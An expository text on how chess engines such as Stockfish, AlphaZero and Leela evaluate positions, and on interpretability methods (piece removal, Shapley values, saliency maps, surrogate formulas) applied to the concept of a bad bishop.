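Stockfish's evaluation also depends on Leela's. According to Stockfish, training for version 18 used more than 100 billion positions with Leela's evaluations. For version 19, the developers used a strong Leela network to rescore hundreds of billions of positions. Stockfish's NNUE is thus in large part a fast imitation of a slower network, and it learns to reproduce whatever Leela's evaluations reflect about bad bishops.

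AlphaZero and Leela receive the board as a stack of 8 × 8 grids, called planes. In Leela's usual format, twelve planes mark the squares of each type of piece for each side, and a thirteenth marks repetition. The network receives these thirteen planes for the current position and each of the seven before it, plus eight planes for castling rights and similar facts, for a total of 112 planes. For position A with White to move, the plane for enemy bishops contains a single 1, on c8. No input combines the bishop with a king or a pawn. Because the input includes earlier positions, the same board can receive different scores depending on the moves that led to it, so anyone who enters A as an isolated position has to decide how to fill the history planes.

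AlphaZero processes the planes with convolutional layers. Each layer recomputes a list of numbers for every square from the square itself and its eight neighbours, using the same weights across the board. The bishop on c8 and the pawn on e6 are both neighbours of d7, so a nonlinear unit at d7 can combine them in the first layer. After two layers, the numbers at d7 can depend on the bishop and all three black pawns, and after three, on White's pawn on d4 as well. AlphaZero has about 20 blocks of two layers each, which is more than enough layers to combine the whole pawn structure with every piece.

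Leela's recent networks are transformers, the type of network that also underlies language models. They hold one list of numbers, called a token, for each of the 64 squares. In each layer, every square collects information from all the others:

$$z_i' = z_i + \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, U z_j$$

Here $z_i$ is the token for square i, U is a matrix of learned weights, and $\alpha_{ij}$ is the share of attention that square i gives to square j. The network computes $\alpha_{ij}$ from the contents of both squares. The token for c8 can therefore draw on e6, d5 and f7 in a single layer, and can weight them more heavily if they hold pawns. Actual networks compute several such sums in parallel and add further nonlinear steps between layers.

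In AlphaZero and Leela, the network's final shared activations feed separate outputs, called heads. The value head predicts the result of the game. AlphaZero's gives a number from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win, while Leela's gives probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss. The policy head gives each legal move a probability, which the search uses to choose which moves to examine first. Stockfish's NNUE outputs only a score, so a plan can influence Stockfish's choice of move only through the scores of later positions.

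A network with a value head and a policy head could use the concept of a bad bishop in either or both. In position A, the concept might lower the value head's estimate of Black's expected result. It might also raise the probability the policy head gives to White moving the knight to c3, on its way to c5, or to Black moving the bishop to a6 on the next turn. If it affected only the policy head, someone studying the value head would find no trace of it, even though it affected the search.

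NNUE's design limits where an interaction can first appear to the inputs or the products that follow the first layer. In AlphaZero and Leela, the relation between the bishop and its pawns can arise in an early layer, build up over several, or appear only near one of the heads. Representing this relation also matters more in these networks. cp4space put Leela's speed in early 2021 at 40,000 positions per second, against 50 million for Stockfish with NNUE, so Leela depends more on evaluating each position well.

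### What the weights show without any positions

NNUE's direct path is the easiest part to read. Its weights form a table of values for every piece on every square, given the king's square and the number of pieces. Training starts from the old material values, such as 781 internal units for a knight and 825 for a bishop on every square, and then adjusts each entry. With the king on g7, for example, one can compare the entries for Black's bishop on c8 and on a6. Because the board is mirrored left to right, a bishop on f8 with the king on b7 shares the c8 bishop's entry.

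Averaging the king-specific weights over the king's squares gives an ordinary piece-square table. Training produces something like this table directly. Stockfish's *Features* describes "virtual" inputs that exist only during training, which for the piece-square inputs represent a piece on a square regardless of where the king is. The program merges their weights into the king-specific ones when it writes the network file, so a reader of the file can only approximate the original weights by averaging. A simple average also counts a king in the middle of a crowded board as heavily as a castled king, even though the network has had far less training on positions with the king in the middle.

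These tables don't give the full value of a piece. Each piece also affects the score through the first layer's products, and training only rewards an accurate total. One network could give a bishop a high value on the direct path and subtract some of it in the small networks, while another did the reverse and produced nearly the same scores. Similarly, a negative direct weight for the pair of bishop and e6-pawn would be suggestive, but the rest of the network might cancel it.

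The meaning of the remaining weights depends on the position. If a sum is below zero, clipping sets it to zero, and a small change in the bishop's weight has no effect. If the sum is within range, the value it is multiplied by scales the effect, and the small network then determines whether it helps or hurts Black. The same weight can therefore lower the bishop's value in position A, raise it in position B and have no effect in a third.

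AlphaZero and Leela have no table of separate weights for each piece on each square. A convolutional layer applies the same weights to a bishop on c8 and one on d7, and after the first layer, a transformer's weights act on tokens that already mix information from many squares. A large attention share from c8 to e6 would show that information moves between those squares, but not whether it lowers the bishop's value. To find that out, researchers have to run positions through the network, for example by removing the bishop and comparing scores or by training probes on the activations.

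## Measuring a piece's value by changing the board

One way to find out what a piece contributes to an engine's score is to take it off the board, evaluate again and subtract. This works with any engine, because it needs only positions and scores. Tang, Davulcu and colleagues (2026), in *PAWN*, define the value of piece x in position P as

$$v_x = E(P) - E(P \setminus x)$$

where E is the engine's evaluation and P∖x is the position without x. Scores are from White's side, so White's pieces usually have positive values and Black's have negative ones.

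Stockfish printed such values for almost five years. A code change recorded in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20210619-0957* (2021) added them to "eval", a command that displays the static evaluation. In a 2026 copy of Stockfish's source code, the program scores the full board with the main network, then removes each piece except the kings in turn. After each removal, it scores the board with the same side to move, takes the difference between the two scores, and puts the piece back. It does no search. The developers deleted this output in April 2026, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260419-0510* (2026), so users of Stockfish 19 have to write a short script to get the same numbers.

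The 2021 change came with a sample position in which Black's bishop on g7 has a value of −3.32 pawns and the one on e8 only −1.62. The lower value is not reliable evidence that the e8 bishop is bad, because that bishop stands between White's queen on d8 and Black's king on g8, and removing it leaves Black in check. The command does not evaluate a position that starts in check, but its removal loop has no such test. Removing Black's pawn on h4 lets Black's rook on h5 attack White's king while it is Black's turn, which cannot happen in a legal game. The network still evaluates that position, and the pawn gets a value of +1.17, as if it helped White.

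Positions A and B, the two endgames with a white knight against a black bishop, avoid this problem. The bishop is the only piece that attacks along lines, and its diagonals miss White's king, so removing any single piece doesn't expose a king. Removing the bishop also keeps both positions in the same piece-count group of the network.

### The same bishop in two pawn structures

The bishop's value in a single position does not show how much the pawns affect it. For that, we need its value in both structures. Let V be the score from Black's side, and let

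$$b(S) = V(S\ \text{with the bishop}) - V(S\ \text{without it})$$

for a pawn structure S. The effect of the structure on the bishop is then b(A) − b(B). This is the same interaction effect as in the earlier calculation for the bishop and the e6-pawn, except that the pawns now change squares instead of disappearing. The numbers in this table are made up:

| | With the bishop | Without the bishop | Bishop's value |
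|---|---|---|---|
| Position A | −0.60 | −3.10 | 2.50 |
| Position B | +0.10 | −3.00 | 3.10 |
| A minus B | −0.70 | −0.10 | −0.60 |

Black is 0.70 pawns worse off in A than in B. When the bishop is removed, a difference of 0.10 remains, which must come from the pawns, the kings and White's knight. The other 0.60 appears only when the bishop is on the board. If we had compared A with B directly, we would have attributed all 0.70 to the bishop.

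Perhaps any extra black piece would be worth less in A, for example because Black's position is cramped. To check, we can put a black knight on c8 instead of the bishop and repeat the calculation. If the knight were worth 2.90 in A and 3.00 in B, then 0.10 of the 0.60 difference would apply to both kinds of piece, leaving 0.50 specific to the bishop.

The result also depends on the scale. Suppose the bishop is worth exactly 3.00 pawns in both structures, so that there is no interaction. Spinnato (2025), in *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP*, converts a score of s centipawns into a winning chance with Lichess's formula:

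$$p(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-0.00368\,s}}$$

With the bishop, Black's chances are 44.5% in A and 50.9% in B. Without it, they are 21.0% and 25.6%. The bishop is now worth 23.5 percentage points in A and 25.3 in B, so the conversion has created an interaction of −1.8 points where there was none. Anyone who reports an interaction should therefore say which scale it is on, and preferably check that it also appears on another.

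Real centipawn scores seem to have a similar problem. Tang and colleagues used Stockfish 17 at depth 20 to compute 12.3 million piece values in positions from grandmaster games. Relative to a pawn, the typical knight was worth 3.29 and the typical bishop 3.54, close to the usual figures. But the typical rook was worth 3.77 instead of about 5, and the typical queen 5.14 instead of 9 or 10. Tang and colleagues suspect this is because Stockfish ties its scores to winning chances. Once a side is a knight or bishop behind, losing more material changes the expected result less and less.

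They also trained a network to predict these values from the board. A simpler model that uses only a piece's type, colour and square values every black bishop on g7 at 539 centipawns. The network values a bad bishop there, facing white pawns on d4, e5 and f4, at 453, and one that supports an attack along an open diagonal at 950. The network correctly values the bad bishop lower, but the two positions differ in much more than their pawns, and 950 is more than the average value of a queen in the data. The network's average error on new games was at least 65 centipawns, about twice Berliner's estimate of the gap between a good and a bad bishop. For an effect of that size, querying the engine directly is better than relying on these predictions.

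### Dividing the score among the pieces

Removal values generally don't add up to the score. Suppose a bishop adds 3.0 pawns to a bare board, a pawn adds 1.0, and the two together add only 3.7 because the pawn obstructs the bishop. The interaction is −0.3. Removing the bishop from the full board lowers the score by 2.7, and removing the pawn instead lowers it by 0.7. These sum to 3.4 rather than 3.7 because each removal value includes the whole interaction.

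The Shapley value, a concept from the theory of cooperative games, avoids this double counting. Imagine placing the pieces on the board one at a time in a random order and noting how much the score changes when piece i arrives. The Shapley value of i is the average change over all possible orders. For n pieces, this is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[V(S\cup\{i\}) - V(S)\bigr]$$

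where N is the set of all the pieces and S is the set already on the board. In the example, the bishop adds 3.0 if it comes first and 2.7 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 2.85. The pawn's is 0.85, and the total is 3.7. Each piece has taken on half of the interaction.

Spinnato gives all the evaluations for a position with three pieces besides the kings. White has rooks on e3 and e4, Black has a queen on c6, and White is to move.

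| Pieces on the board | White's winning chance |
|---|---|
| Kings only | 50.0% |
| Rook e3 | 98.0% |
| Rook e4 | 98.3% |
| Queen | 1.7% |
| Both rooks | 99.7% |
| Rook e3 and queen | 28.3% |
| Rook e4 and queen | 27.7% |
| All three | 50.0% |

The rook on e3 adds 48.0 points if it arrives first, 1.4 after the other rook, 26.6 after the queen, and 22.3 if it arrives last. It comes first in two of the six possible orders and last in two, while each of the other cases occurs once. Its Shapley value is therefore

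$$\tfrac{1}{3}(48.0) + \tfrac{1}{6}(1.4) + \tfrac{1}{6}(26.6) + \tfrac{1}{3}(22.3) \approx 28$$

The other rook also gets +28 and the queen gets −56, so the values sum to zero, as they must in an even position. A player would probably notice that the queen pins the rook on e4 to White's king, but the rooks' equal values don't reflect the pin.

### Spinnato's explanations of whole positions

Spinnato applies this calculation to ordinary positions with SHAP, a widely used software method for estimating Shapley values. Each position becomes a list with one entry for each piece other than the kings. The entry is one if the piece is on its square and zero if it is missing. The kings always stay on the board, and the side to move and the castling rights don't change. The baseline is a board with only the kings, which counts as a 50% chance for White.

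Some of the resulting boards are illegal. When the engine rejects a board, the program gives the move to the other side and tries again. If that fails too, it records a 50% chance, even if one side has an extra queen. Stockfish 17.1 gets five seconds for the original position and a tenth of a second for each altered one, with at most 10,000 altered boards per position. Spinnato puts the practical limit at about 14 pieces besides the kings, and analyzing a position of that size takes around five minutes. Fourteen pieces have 16,384 subsets, which exceeds the 10,000-board cap, so the values at that size are estimates from a sample.

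One of Spinnato's examples is an endgame with a bad bishop. White has a bishop on e7 and pawns on c5, e3 and g3, all on dark squares like the bishop. Black has a knight on e5 and three pawns. The bishop's value is +0.27 and the knight's is −0.40, which Spinnato takes as confirmation that the knight is the better piece. But White's winning chance is only 11%, and because the values have to add up to that result, Black's pieces must have larger values in total than White's, whatever the reason for Black's advantage. In another example, a trapped black rook is worth 0.32 to Black and a free white rook is worth 0.56 to White, but there White is winning. Neither example separates the effect of a piece's poor placement from the effect of its side losing. Comparing the same bishop across two pawn structures would be a better test.

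Spinnato also shows a white pawn with a value of −0.16, meaning that it hurts White. The pawn stands on f4, between White's rook on f3 and Black's king on f7. Spinnato's shorter online account explains that White would be checkmating Black without it. But White is to move in the original position, so removing the pawn leaves an illegal position, with Black already in check. The program then gives Black the move, and Black is checkmated. The pawn does block the rook, but part of its negative value comes from White getting a check without using a move, and the size of that value depends on how the program repairs illegal positions.

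The paper also compares engines. In a position from a 2018 game between Stockfish and AlphaZero, White's rook on f6 is worth 0.41 and Black's queen on h8 is worth 0.30 in Black's favour by Stockfish's evaluations, while both pieces are worth 0.35 by Leela's. All of this evidence is from selected examples. Spinnato did not test the values against expert judgements or measure whether they help players, and leaves the question of learning to future work.

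### What a value for each piece leaves out

A Shapley value averages a piece's contribution over many boards, not just the position being evaluated. In position A, there are eight pieces besides the kings. In one order out of eight, the bishop is added when only the kings are on the board, and it contributes nothing because a king and bishop cannot force checkmate. More importantly for strategy, the bishop is added after all six pawns in only one order out of seven. In the other six-sevenths of orders, its contribution is measured with an incomplete pawn structure. A bishop that is bad because of a pawn chain will therefore get much of its value from boards where the chain is broken.

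Treating the six pawns as a single unit would leave three units (the bishop, the knight and the pawns). The pawn structure would then be complete when the bishop is added in half of the possible orders. Spinnato suggests grouping pieces to save computation, but grouping the pawns would also make the values more relevant to pawn structure.

Pairwise interaction values would add the information that averaging hides. In the example with two rooks and a queen, the interaction between the rooks is

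$$99.7 - 98.0 - 98.3 + 50.0 = -46.6$$

points without the queen on the board, because one rook already wins and the second has almost nothing to add. With the queen there, it is only −4.3. The interaction between the queen and the rook on e3 is −21.4 points without the other rook and +20.9 with it. Those two numbers average out to almost exactly zero, which would suggest that the queen and the rook don't affect each other at all. It is therefore important to report the interaction on the actual board and not only the average over all boards.

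Position A has 28 pairs of pieces, and six of them combine the bishop with a pawn. If the bishop's interaction were strongly negative with the e6-pawn but weak with the f7-pawn, a student could see which pawn is the problem, which isn't possible from a single value for the bishop. Pairs still miss relations among three pieces, such as the bishop, the e6-pawn and the white pawn that blocks it.

*Explainability is NOT a Game* makes a more general objection to Shapley values, arguing that they can assign more importance to features that are irrelevant to a prediction than to relevant ones. In chess, a piece that makes no difference in the current position can still get a substantial value because it matters when other pieces are removed.

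### Maps of the pieces behind a move

Before anyone divided up a chess evaluation this way, researchers used piece removal to draw saliency maps, which shade each square by how much it matters to the engine's output. In *Explain Your Move*, Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) wanted maps that explain a particular move. In one of their examples, Stockfish moves a bishop to b6 and traps Black's rook and queen. Removing White's queen changes the score greatly, so earlier methods highlighted that queen, although it has nothing to do with the trap.

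Their method, called SARFA, uses Q(s, a), the engine's score for move a in position s. It first converts the scores of all the moves into shares that sum to 1:

$$P(s,a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')}}$$

After removing a piece, it measures how far the chosen move's share falls, Δp. It also measures how much the other moves' shares change relative to each other, D, and converts this into K = 1/(1 + D), which is close to 1 if they hardly change. The piece's importance is

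$$\frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K+\Delta p}$$

This measure of a piece's importance is high only if removing the piece lowers the score of the chosen move in particular and leaves the ranking of the alternatives mostly unchanged. Removing White's queen lowers the scores of all moves by similar amounts, so Δp is small and the queen is left unshaded.

Puri and colleagues gave 15 puzzles to 40 players rated between 1600 and 2000, roughly the level of strong club players. Each puzzle came with no map, a map from SARFA, or a map from an earlier method.

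| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 78 seconds |
| SARFA | 72% | 67 seconds |
| Greydanus and colleagues' method (2018) | 41% | 71 seconds |
| Iyer and colleagues' method (2018) | 25% | 102 seconds |

The paper's text describes the maps from Iyer's method as slightly better than no map, but these figures show that players did much worse with them, so a poor map can be worse than none. The gain from SARFA is harder to interpret because its maps explain the winning move, which gives away part of the solution. Players may have solved more puzzles without understanding more.

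The puzzles were also tactical, with a single correct move, so the study provides little evidence about strategic features. SARFA scores a square by removing the piece on it, so it cannot highlight an empty square such as c5, where White wants to put the knight in position A. Puri and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and add that scoring pieces one at a time ignores how they depend on each other.

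*Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents* (Pálsson, 2024) examines how far to trust such maps. Pálsson and Yngvi Björnsson trained a network like AlphaZero on Breakthrough, a game in which all pieces move somewhat like pawns and the first player to reach the far side wins. Removing a piece in Breakthrough usually leaves a valid position, so one can play the game out without it.

The experiment used 10,000 positions. In positions the network rated as even, the player to move won 51% of the games. Removing the piece that simple removal ranked as most important lowered this to 31%. Removing the piece ranked highest by Shapley sampling, which estimates Shapley values from random orders, lowered it to 38%. Simple removal was therefore better at finding a single critical piece.

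Simple removal was much worse at ranking the other pieces. When the researchers took pieces away gradually, starting with the least important, players kept winning longer with the rankings from Shapley sampling and from LIME, a method that fits a simple formula to many altered boards. Simple removal also did worst at recognizing the piece that would win the game four half-moves later. A likely reason is that pieces can stand in for each other. In Spinnato's example without the queen, removing either rook lowers White's evaluation by less than two points, but removing both lowers it by almost 50, so a map based on removing one piece at a time would leave both rooks unshaded.

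Readers may also trust a saliency map too much. Pálsson cites an image-recognition study in which people used these maps to judge which concepts mattered to a network. They were right 52% of the time but felt very confident.

### When the altered board is a different kind of position

Shapley values require a function that can evaluate incomplete inputs, which Wäldchen, Huber and Pokutta (2022), in *Training Characteristic Functions with Reinforcement Learning*, call a characteristic function. A chess engine doesn't quite do this, because it treats every board as complete. If we remove the bishop from position A, the engine scores a different position in which Black is a piece down, rather than the same position with the bishop unknown. Boards with many pieces missing may also be unlike anything in the network's training data, so we have little reason to trust its scores for them.

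Even when removing a piece leaves a legal and ordinary position, the change in score can be misleading because the removal has side effects. Removing a pawn, for example, opens a file for the rook behind it. White's pawns on a2 and h2 have low predicted values for this reason in an opening position that Tang and colleagues analyse. In position A, we might remove the e6-pawn to measure how much it restricts the bishop. But that pawn also protects the d5-pawn, which White's knight could then attack from c3. The change in score would therefore combine the effects of freeing the bishop and weakening d5.

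Search makes such side effects larger. A static score may or may not reflect the weakness of the d5-pawn, but when the score comes from a search, the engine looks for a way to win the pawn and includes the result. The developer of the browser extension LiChess Tools built a command that calculates piece values with Stockfish 16.1 at depth 20, and describes the results in *The REAL value of chess pieces*. In one puzzle, a black rook on f8 has a value of zero because White will capture it in any reasonable continuation. A pawn has a negative value because the game would be a draw without it, but the opponent is winning by 10 pawns with it. Both values correctly reflect how the game will go, but a player would not call the rook's square bad or the pawn structure weak on that basis.

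The static value of b(A) − b(B) therefore measures what the network's score reflects about the bishop and the pawns. The searched value measures how much the structure affects the bishop's value after many moves of good play by both sides, during which the bishop may escape or White may win a pawn. If the two values differ, the principal variations with and without the bishop can show whether a tactic is the cause.

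Moving a piece instead of removing it keeps the material the same. *Explaining a chess agents moves using local interpretable model agnostic explanations* adapts LIME to move pieces, which also allows it to estimate the importance of a king. On 102 puzzles, the adapted method performed about as well as existing ones.

For the bad bishop, we could move Black's pawns from d5 and e6 to g6 and h7 and leave White's pawns where they are. This frees the bishop without changing the number of pawns, and avoids the problem of White's pawns differing between A and B. But it also gives White a passed pawn on the d-file, which makes the bishop worth more if it can help stop that pawn. Almost any change to the pawns has such side effects, so we need many pairs of structures with different side effects to get a reliable estimate.

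## Fitting a readable formula to an engine's evaluations

Removing or moving pieces shows what matters in one position. To learn what affects an engine's scores in general, researchers take many positions, describe each one by a few named concepts, and fit a simple formula that predicts the scores from those concepts. This formula, called a surrogate model, imitates the complicated evaluation with weights that are easy to read. The method recovers the familiar piece values fairly easily but does much worse with concepts like the bad bishop, mostly because of the formula's form.

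### How to fit and read a surrogate model

The usual surrogate is a weighted sum. For position n, let $y_n$ be the engine's static score and let $c_{n1}, \dots, c_{nJ}$ be the values of J concepts, such as White's pawns minus Black's. The predicted score is

$$\hat y_n = b + \sum_{j=1}^{J} w_j\,c_{nj}$$

A program chooses $b$ and the weights $w_j$ so that the predictions come as close as possible to the scores. If the weight for knights is three times the weight for pawns, the formula values a knight at three pawns.

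"As close as possible" can mean the smallest sum of squared errors, $\sum (y_n-\hat y_n)^2$, or the smallest sum of absolute errors, $\sum |y_n-\hat y_n|$. The choice affects the weights. Suppose an extra knight raises the score by 3 pawns in nine positions and by nothing in a tenth. A weight of 2.7, the mean, minimizes the squared error, while a weight of 3, the median, minimizes the absolute error. McGrath and colleagues, who studied AlphaZero, used absolute errors because squared errors gave piece weights that were consistently too low. Tang and colleagues, who predicted the effect of removing a piece, used a compromise called the Huber loss, which squares small errors but counts large ones only in proportion to their size. The Huber loss, a rescaling of the target values and some other changes together cut the average error of their simplest models from about 133 centipawns to 78.

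The standard measure of fit is r², the share of the variation in the scores that the formula accounts for:

$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_n (y_n-\hat y_n)^2}{\sum_n (y_n-\bar y)^2}$$

Here $\bar y$ is the average score. An r² of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means the formula does no better than predicting the average every time. At an r² of 0.5, the typical error is still √0.5 ≈ 71% of the scores' standard deviation (their typical distance from the average).

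A formula with a high r² may still work differently from the engine, because it only has to give similar scores on similar positions. If r² is low, the weights describe only part of what determines the engine's scores.

The fitted values also depend on which positions are sampled. Pav (2025), in *Inferring Piece Value in Chess and Chess Variants*, fitted piece values to the results of about four million human games on Lichess, taking one position from each. When he excluded positions where the next move was a capture, the value of a knight rose from 147 to 195 rating points. Material counts taken mid-exchange are misleading, as in Shannon's example of a queen trade.

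### AlphaZero's value head during training

The first fits to AlphaZero used game results instead of evaluations. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues, 2020) predicted the outcomes of AlphaZero's self-play games, played at one second per move, from differences in piece counts alone. With a pawn set to 1, the fitted values were 3.05 for a knight, 3.33 for a bishop, 5.63 for a rook and 9.5 for a queen.

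In 2022, McGrath and colleagues fitted the value head directly. Its output lies between −1 and +1, so they put the weighted sum through a function with the same range:

$$\hat v = \tanh\Bigl(b + \sum_j w_j c_j\Bigr)$$

Tanh turns 1 into 0.76 and 2 into 0.96, so a second advantage of the same size adds much less than the first. But tanh only rescales the total, and the sum inside the brackets still has no term for how a bishop and its pawns act together.

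The researchers fitted each formula on 100,000 positions and tested it on 30,000 others. They repeated this for versions of the network saved at different points in its million-step training. For piece values, they used only positions in which the players had different numbers of at least one type of piece. The fitted values were close to the conventional ones after about 128,000 training steps.

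A second formula used six terms from the handwritten evaluation of Stockfish 8, an engine from 2016: material, imbalance, king safety, mobility, space and threats. McGrath and colleagues divided each term by its standard deviation, so that its weight gives the effect of a typical change in that term. Without this step, a term would get a small weight just because the programmers had measured it in large numbers.

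Material started to matter at about 16,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility followed from 32,000 steps on, while space came late and kept a low weight. Before he saw any of these results, Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, had looked at games between successive versions. He thought the version at 32,000 steps beat the one at 16,000 because it judged material better, and that the version at 64,000 steps was stronger mainly in king safety. His judgement supports the order in which the weights appeared.

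Imbalance, which includes the bonus for having both bishops, ended up with a small negative weight. Imbalance and material both depend on the piece counts, so this weight may only be correcting an error in what the material term predicts. It therefore doesn't show that having the bishop pair lowers AlphaZero's evaluation.

None of the six terms describes the pawn structure or how well a bishop is placed. Pawns affect the formula only indirectly, for example through mobility. The formula could therefore fit AlphaZero's values fairly well, and we would still learn nothing from it about bad bishops.

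### Stockfish 14.1 and its own handwritten terms

Pálsson and Björnsson (2023), in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, applied the method to Stockfish 14.1, which contained both a neural network and the handwritten evaluation, so they could compare two scores for the same position. They drew 100,000 positions at random from a set that Leela had generated and recorded both static scores and the handwritten terms for each. They minimized squared errors, which gave slightly lower piece values than the other kind of error, as McGrath and colleagues had found, but the choice did not change the comparison between the two evaluations.

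When the formula used only piece counts, both evaluations gave values near the textbook 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. The network's values were slightly lower than these and the handwritten evaluation's slightly higher, especially for the queen. Pálsson and Björnsson also fitted separate formulas for positions with 25–32, 17–24, 9–16 and at most 8 pieces on the board. In both evaluations, the other pieces lost value relative to pawns as the board emptied.

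Pav's human games show the same trend. Between about the fifth and tenth moves, a queen was worth 16.6 ordinary pawns and a knight 4.2. Between the 45th and 50th, a queen was worth 8.5 and a knight 2.9. The pieces gained value during the game, but pawns gained it faster. This is one reason a single table of piece values, fitted to positions from all phases, describes few positions well.

Next, Pálsson and Björnsson used all 13 handwritten terms to predict each of the two scores. For the handwritten evaluation, the fit gave an r² of 0.999, which confirms that the terms add up to the score. For the network, r² was only 0.497 (as shown in the reprint in Pálsson's thesis), so even the best weighted sum of these terms left slightly more than half of the variation in the network's scores unexplained.

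They used Shapley values to divide the formula's r² among its terms. A term's Shapley value is the average increase in r² from adding it to the formula, taken over all orders of adding the terms. The last column of the table shows each of the network's Shapley values as a fraction of their total.

| Term | Handwritten evaluation | Network | Network, as a share of its total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 0.573 | 0.412 | 55% |
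| Winnable (adjusts for endings that are hard to win) | 0.147 | 0.187 | 25% |
| Passed pawns | 0.045 | 0.055 | 7% |
| Imbalance | 0.076 | 0.040 | 5% |
| Mobility | 0.035 | 0.023 | 3% |
| King safety | 0.086 | 0.019 | 3% |
| Threats | 0.012 | 0.004 | 0.5% |
| Bishops | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.3% |
| Pawns | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| Rooks, space, knights and queens together | 0.019 | 0.006 | 0.8% |
| Total | 1.000 | 0.749 | 100% |

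Shapley values must add up to the r² of the full formula. They do for the handwritten evaluation, but the network's values add up to 0.749 instead of 0.497, and Pálsson and Björnsson do not explain the difference. The order of the terms is probably more reliable than their exact Shapley values.

This affects the paper's conclusion that the network puts less weight on material. The network's value for material is lower (0.412 against 0.573), but material's share of the total is almost equal in the two evaluations, at 55% and 57%. After this adjustment, passed pawns still have a greater role in the network's evaluation, and king safety still has a much smaller one.

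A low value for king safety means that Stockfish's handwritten king-safety formula poorly describes how the network's scores respond to danger, not that the network ignores attacks on the king. Pálsson and Björnsson looked at positions in which the handwritten evaluation and the network disagreed about who was better. The handwritten evaluation often exaggerated the danger when a queen or rook could attack the king immediately, while the network's scores were more realistic.

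The network's evaluations also reflected some tactics without search. In one position, a white knight on e4 can jump to f6, where it attacks both Black's king and a rook. The network's static score favoured White, but the handwritten score did not. None of the 13 terms describes this fork, so its effect on the network's score is part of the half of the variation that the formula does not explain.

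### Why a tiny share does not make pawn structure unimportant

For four reasons, the value of 0.001 for pawns does not show that pawn structure barely affects the evaluations of Stockfish's network.

First, the label "pawns" doesn't cover every feature that involves pawns. The handwritten evaluation counts passed pawns, the king's pawn cover and the penalty for pawns on the bishop's colour under other terms, so none of the 63 units it takes off for Black's bad bishop in position A appears under "pawns".

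Another reason is that terms can be correlated. When two concepts tend to occur together, a fit can assign their shared effect to either one, and Shapley values divide it between them. Pav's regression shows how much a weight can depend on the other terms. A pawn was worth 67.6 rating points when the formula contained only piece counts. After he added terms for passed pawns, an ordinary pawn was worth 56.1, and a passed pawn one step from promotion was worth another 140, which brings it to about the value of a knight. The games were the same in both fits, and the values of knights and bishops did not change. The first pawn weight was an average over ordinary and passed pawns.

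Rare features also explain little variation, even if they have a large effect where they occur. If a feature is present in a fraction p of positions and changes the score by d, its contribution to the variance is

$$p\,(1-p)\,d^2$$

Suppose a pawn weakness occurs in 5% of positions and lowers the score by half a pawn. The variance of its effect is 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.5², or about 0.012. If the scores have a standard deviation of 3 pawns, their variance is 9, so the weakness accounts for about 0.13% of the total. A player would still care about a half-pawn disadvantage. Material accounts for a large share of the variance partly because random samples include many positions in which one side is far ahead.

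Pálsson and Björnsson's data illustrate the difference between a share and an effect. In another fit, they replaced material with piece counts and added yes/no concepts such as doubled pawns, isolated pawns, the bishop pair and control of an open file. The weights showed that the network tends to score a side higher when its opponent has doubled pawns. So an aspect of pawn structure had a recognizable effect in this network, even though the "pawns" term explained almost nothing for the same network.

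For the bad bishop, the main reason is that a weighted sum omits interactions. Suppose that having blocked central pawns lowers a side's score by 0.3 pawns if it has a bishop and raises the score by 0.3 if it has a knight, and that both cases are equally common. The best single weight for blocked pawns is then zero, even though they change the score in every position where they occur.

### Adding a term for the bishop and its blocked pawns

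The remedy is to let the formula contain pairs of concepts. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025), a paper on readable models in general, describes the lack of interactions as a key limitation of older additive models and says that pairwise terms increase accuracy while keeping the model readable. The general form, as *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) gives it, is

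$$\mathbb{E}[y] = \beta_0 + \sum_i f_i(z_i) + \sum_{i,j} f_{i,j}(z_i, z_j)$$

Each $f_i$ is a curve showing the effect of one concept, and each $f_{i,j}$ is a grid of values showing how two concepts interact. In chess, one axis of the grid could be the number of blocked pawns and the other the number of squares the bishop can reach.

The simplest version multiplies two concepts. Let B be 1 if Black has a light-squared bishop and 0 otherwise, and let K be the number of Black's blocked pawns on light squares. K is 2 in position A and 0 in position B. The invented scores from the earlier comparison of these positions, in which the bishop was worth 2.50 pawns in A and 3.10 in B, fit this formula exactly:

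$$\hat y = -3.00 + 3.10\,B - 0.05\,K - 0.30\,BK$$

The scores are from Black's side. Collecting the terms that depend on the bishop gives 3.10 − 0.30K. The bishop is worth 3.10 pawns if none of Black's light-squared pawns is blocked, and 0.30 less for each one that is. The weight of −0.05 is the effect of each blocked pawn when Black has no such bishop. In the complete formula, 3.10 is not the bishop's average value, so it should not be compared with the bishop's weight in a formula without the product.

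Leaving out the product and minimizing the squared error over the same four scores gives

$$\hat y = -2.85 + 2.80\,B - 0.20\,K$$

Without the product term, the bishop is worth 2.80 pawns in both positions, and a blocked pawn carries a penalty of 0.20 even if Black has no bishop. This formula still has an r² of 0.989. Including the product adds only 0.011, because nearly all of the variation comes from whether Black has the bishop. A researcher who kept only the terms that clearly improved r² might discard the one that describes the bad bishop.

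Software that chooses pairs automatically for such models has the same weakness. Stockfish's 13 terms form 78 pairs, and a program that keeps the most useful ones may leave out a pair that matters only occasionally. The wind-farm paper proposes training the full model first and then having an expert remove or add terms, even if that makes the model somewhat less accurate. In chess, a strong player could likewise require the model to include the pair for the bishop and its blocked pawns.

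With real scores, the weight on BK would need several checks. The sample must contain enough positions with blocked pawns and no bishop, or the fit cannot separate the effect of K from that of BK. The formula should also include the product of the bishop and blocked pawns on dark squares. If the weight on that product were just as negative, the closed position in general would be lowering the bishop's value, and the colour of the pawns' squares would be irrelevant. A similar product for knights would show whether blocked pawns reduce the value of any minor piece. Finally, the weight on BK should keep its sign on new positions and in separate fits for middlegames and endgames.

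### Piece-square values and newer networks

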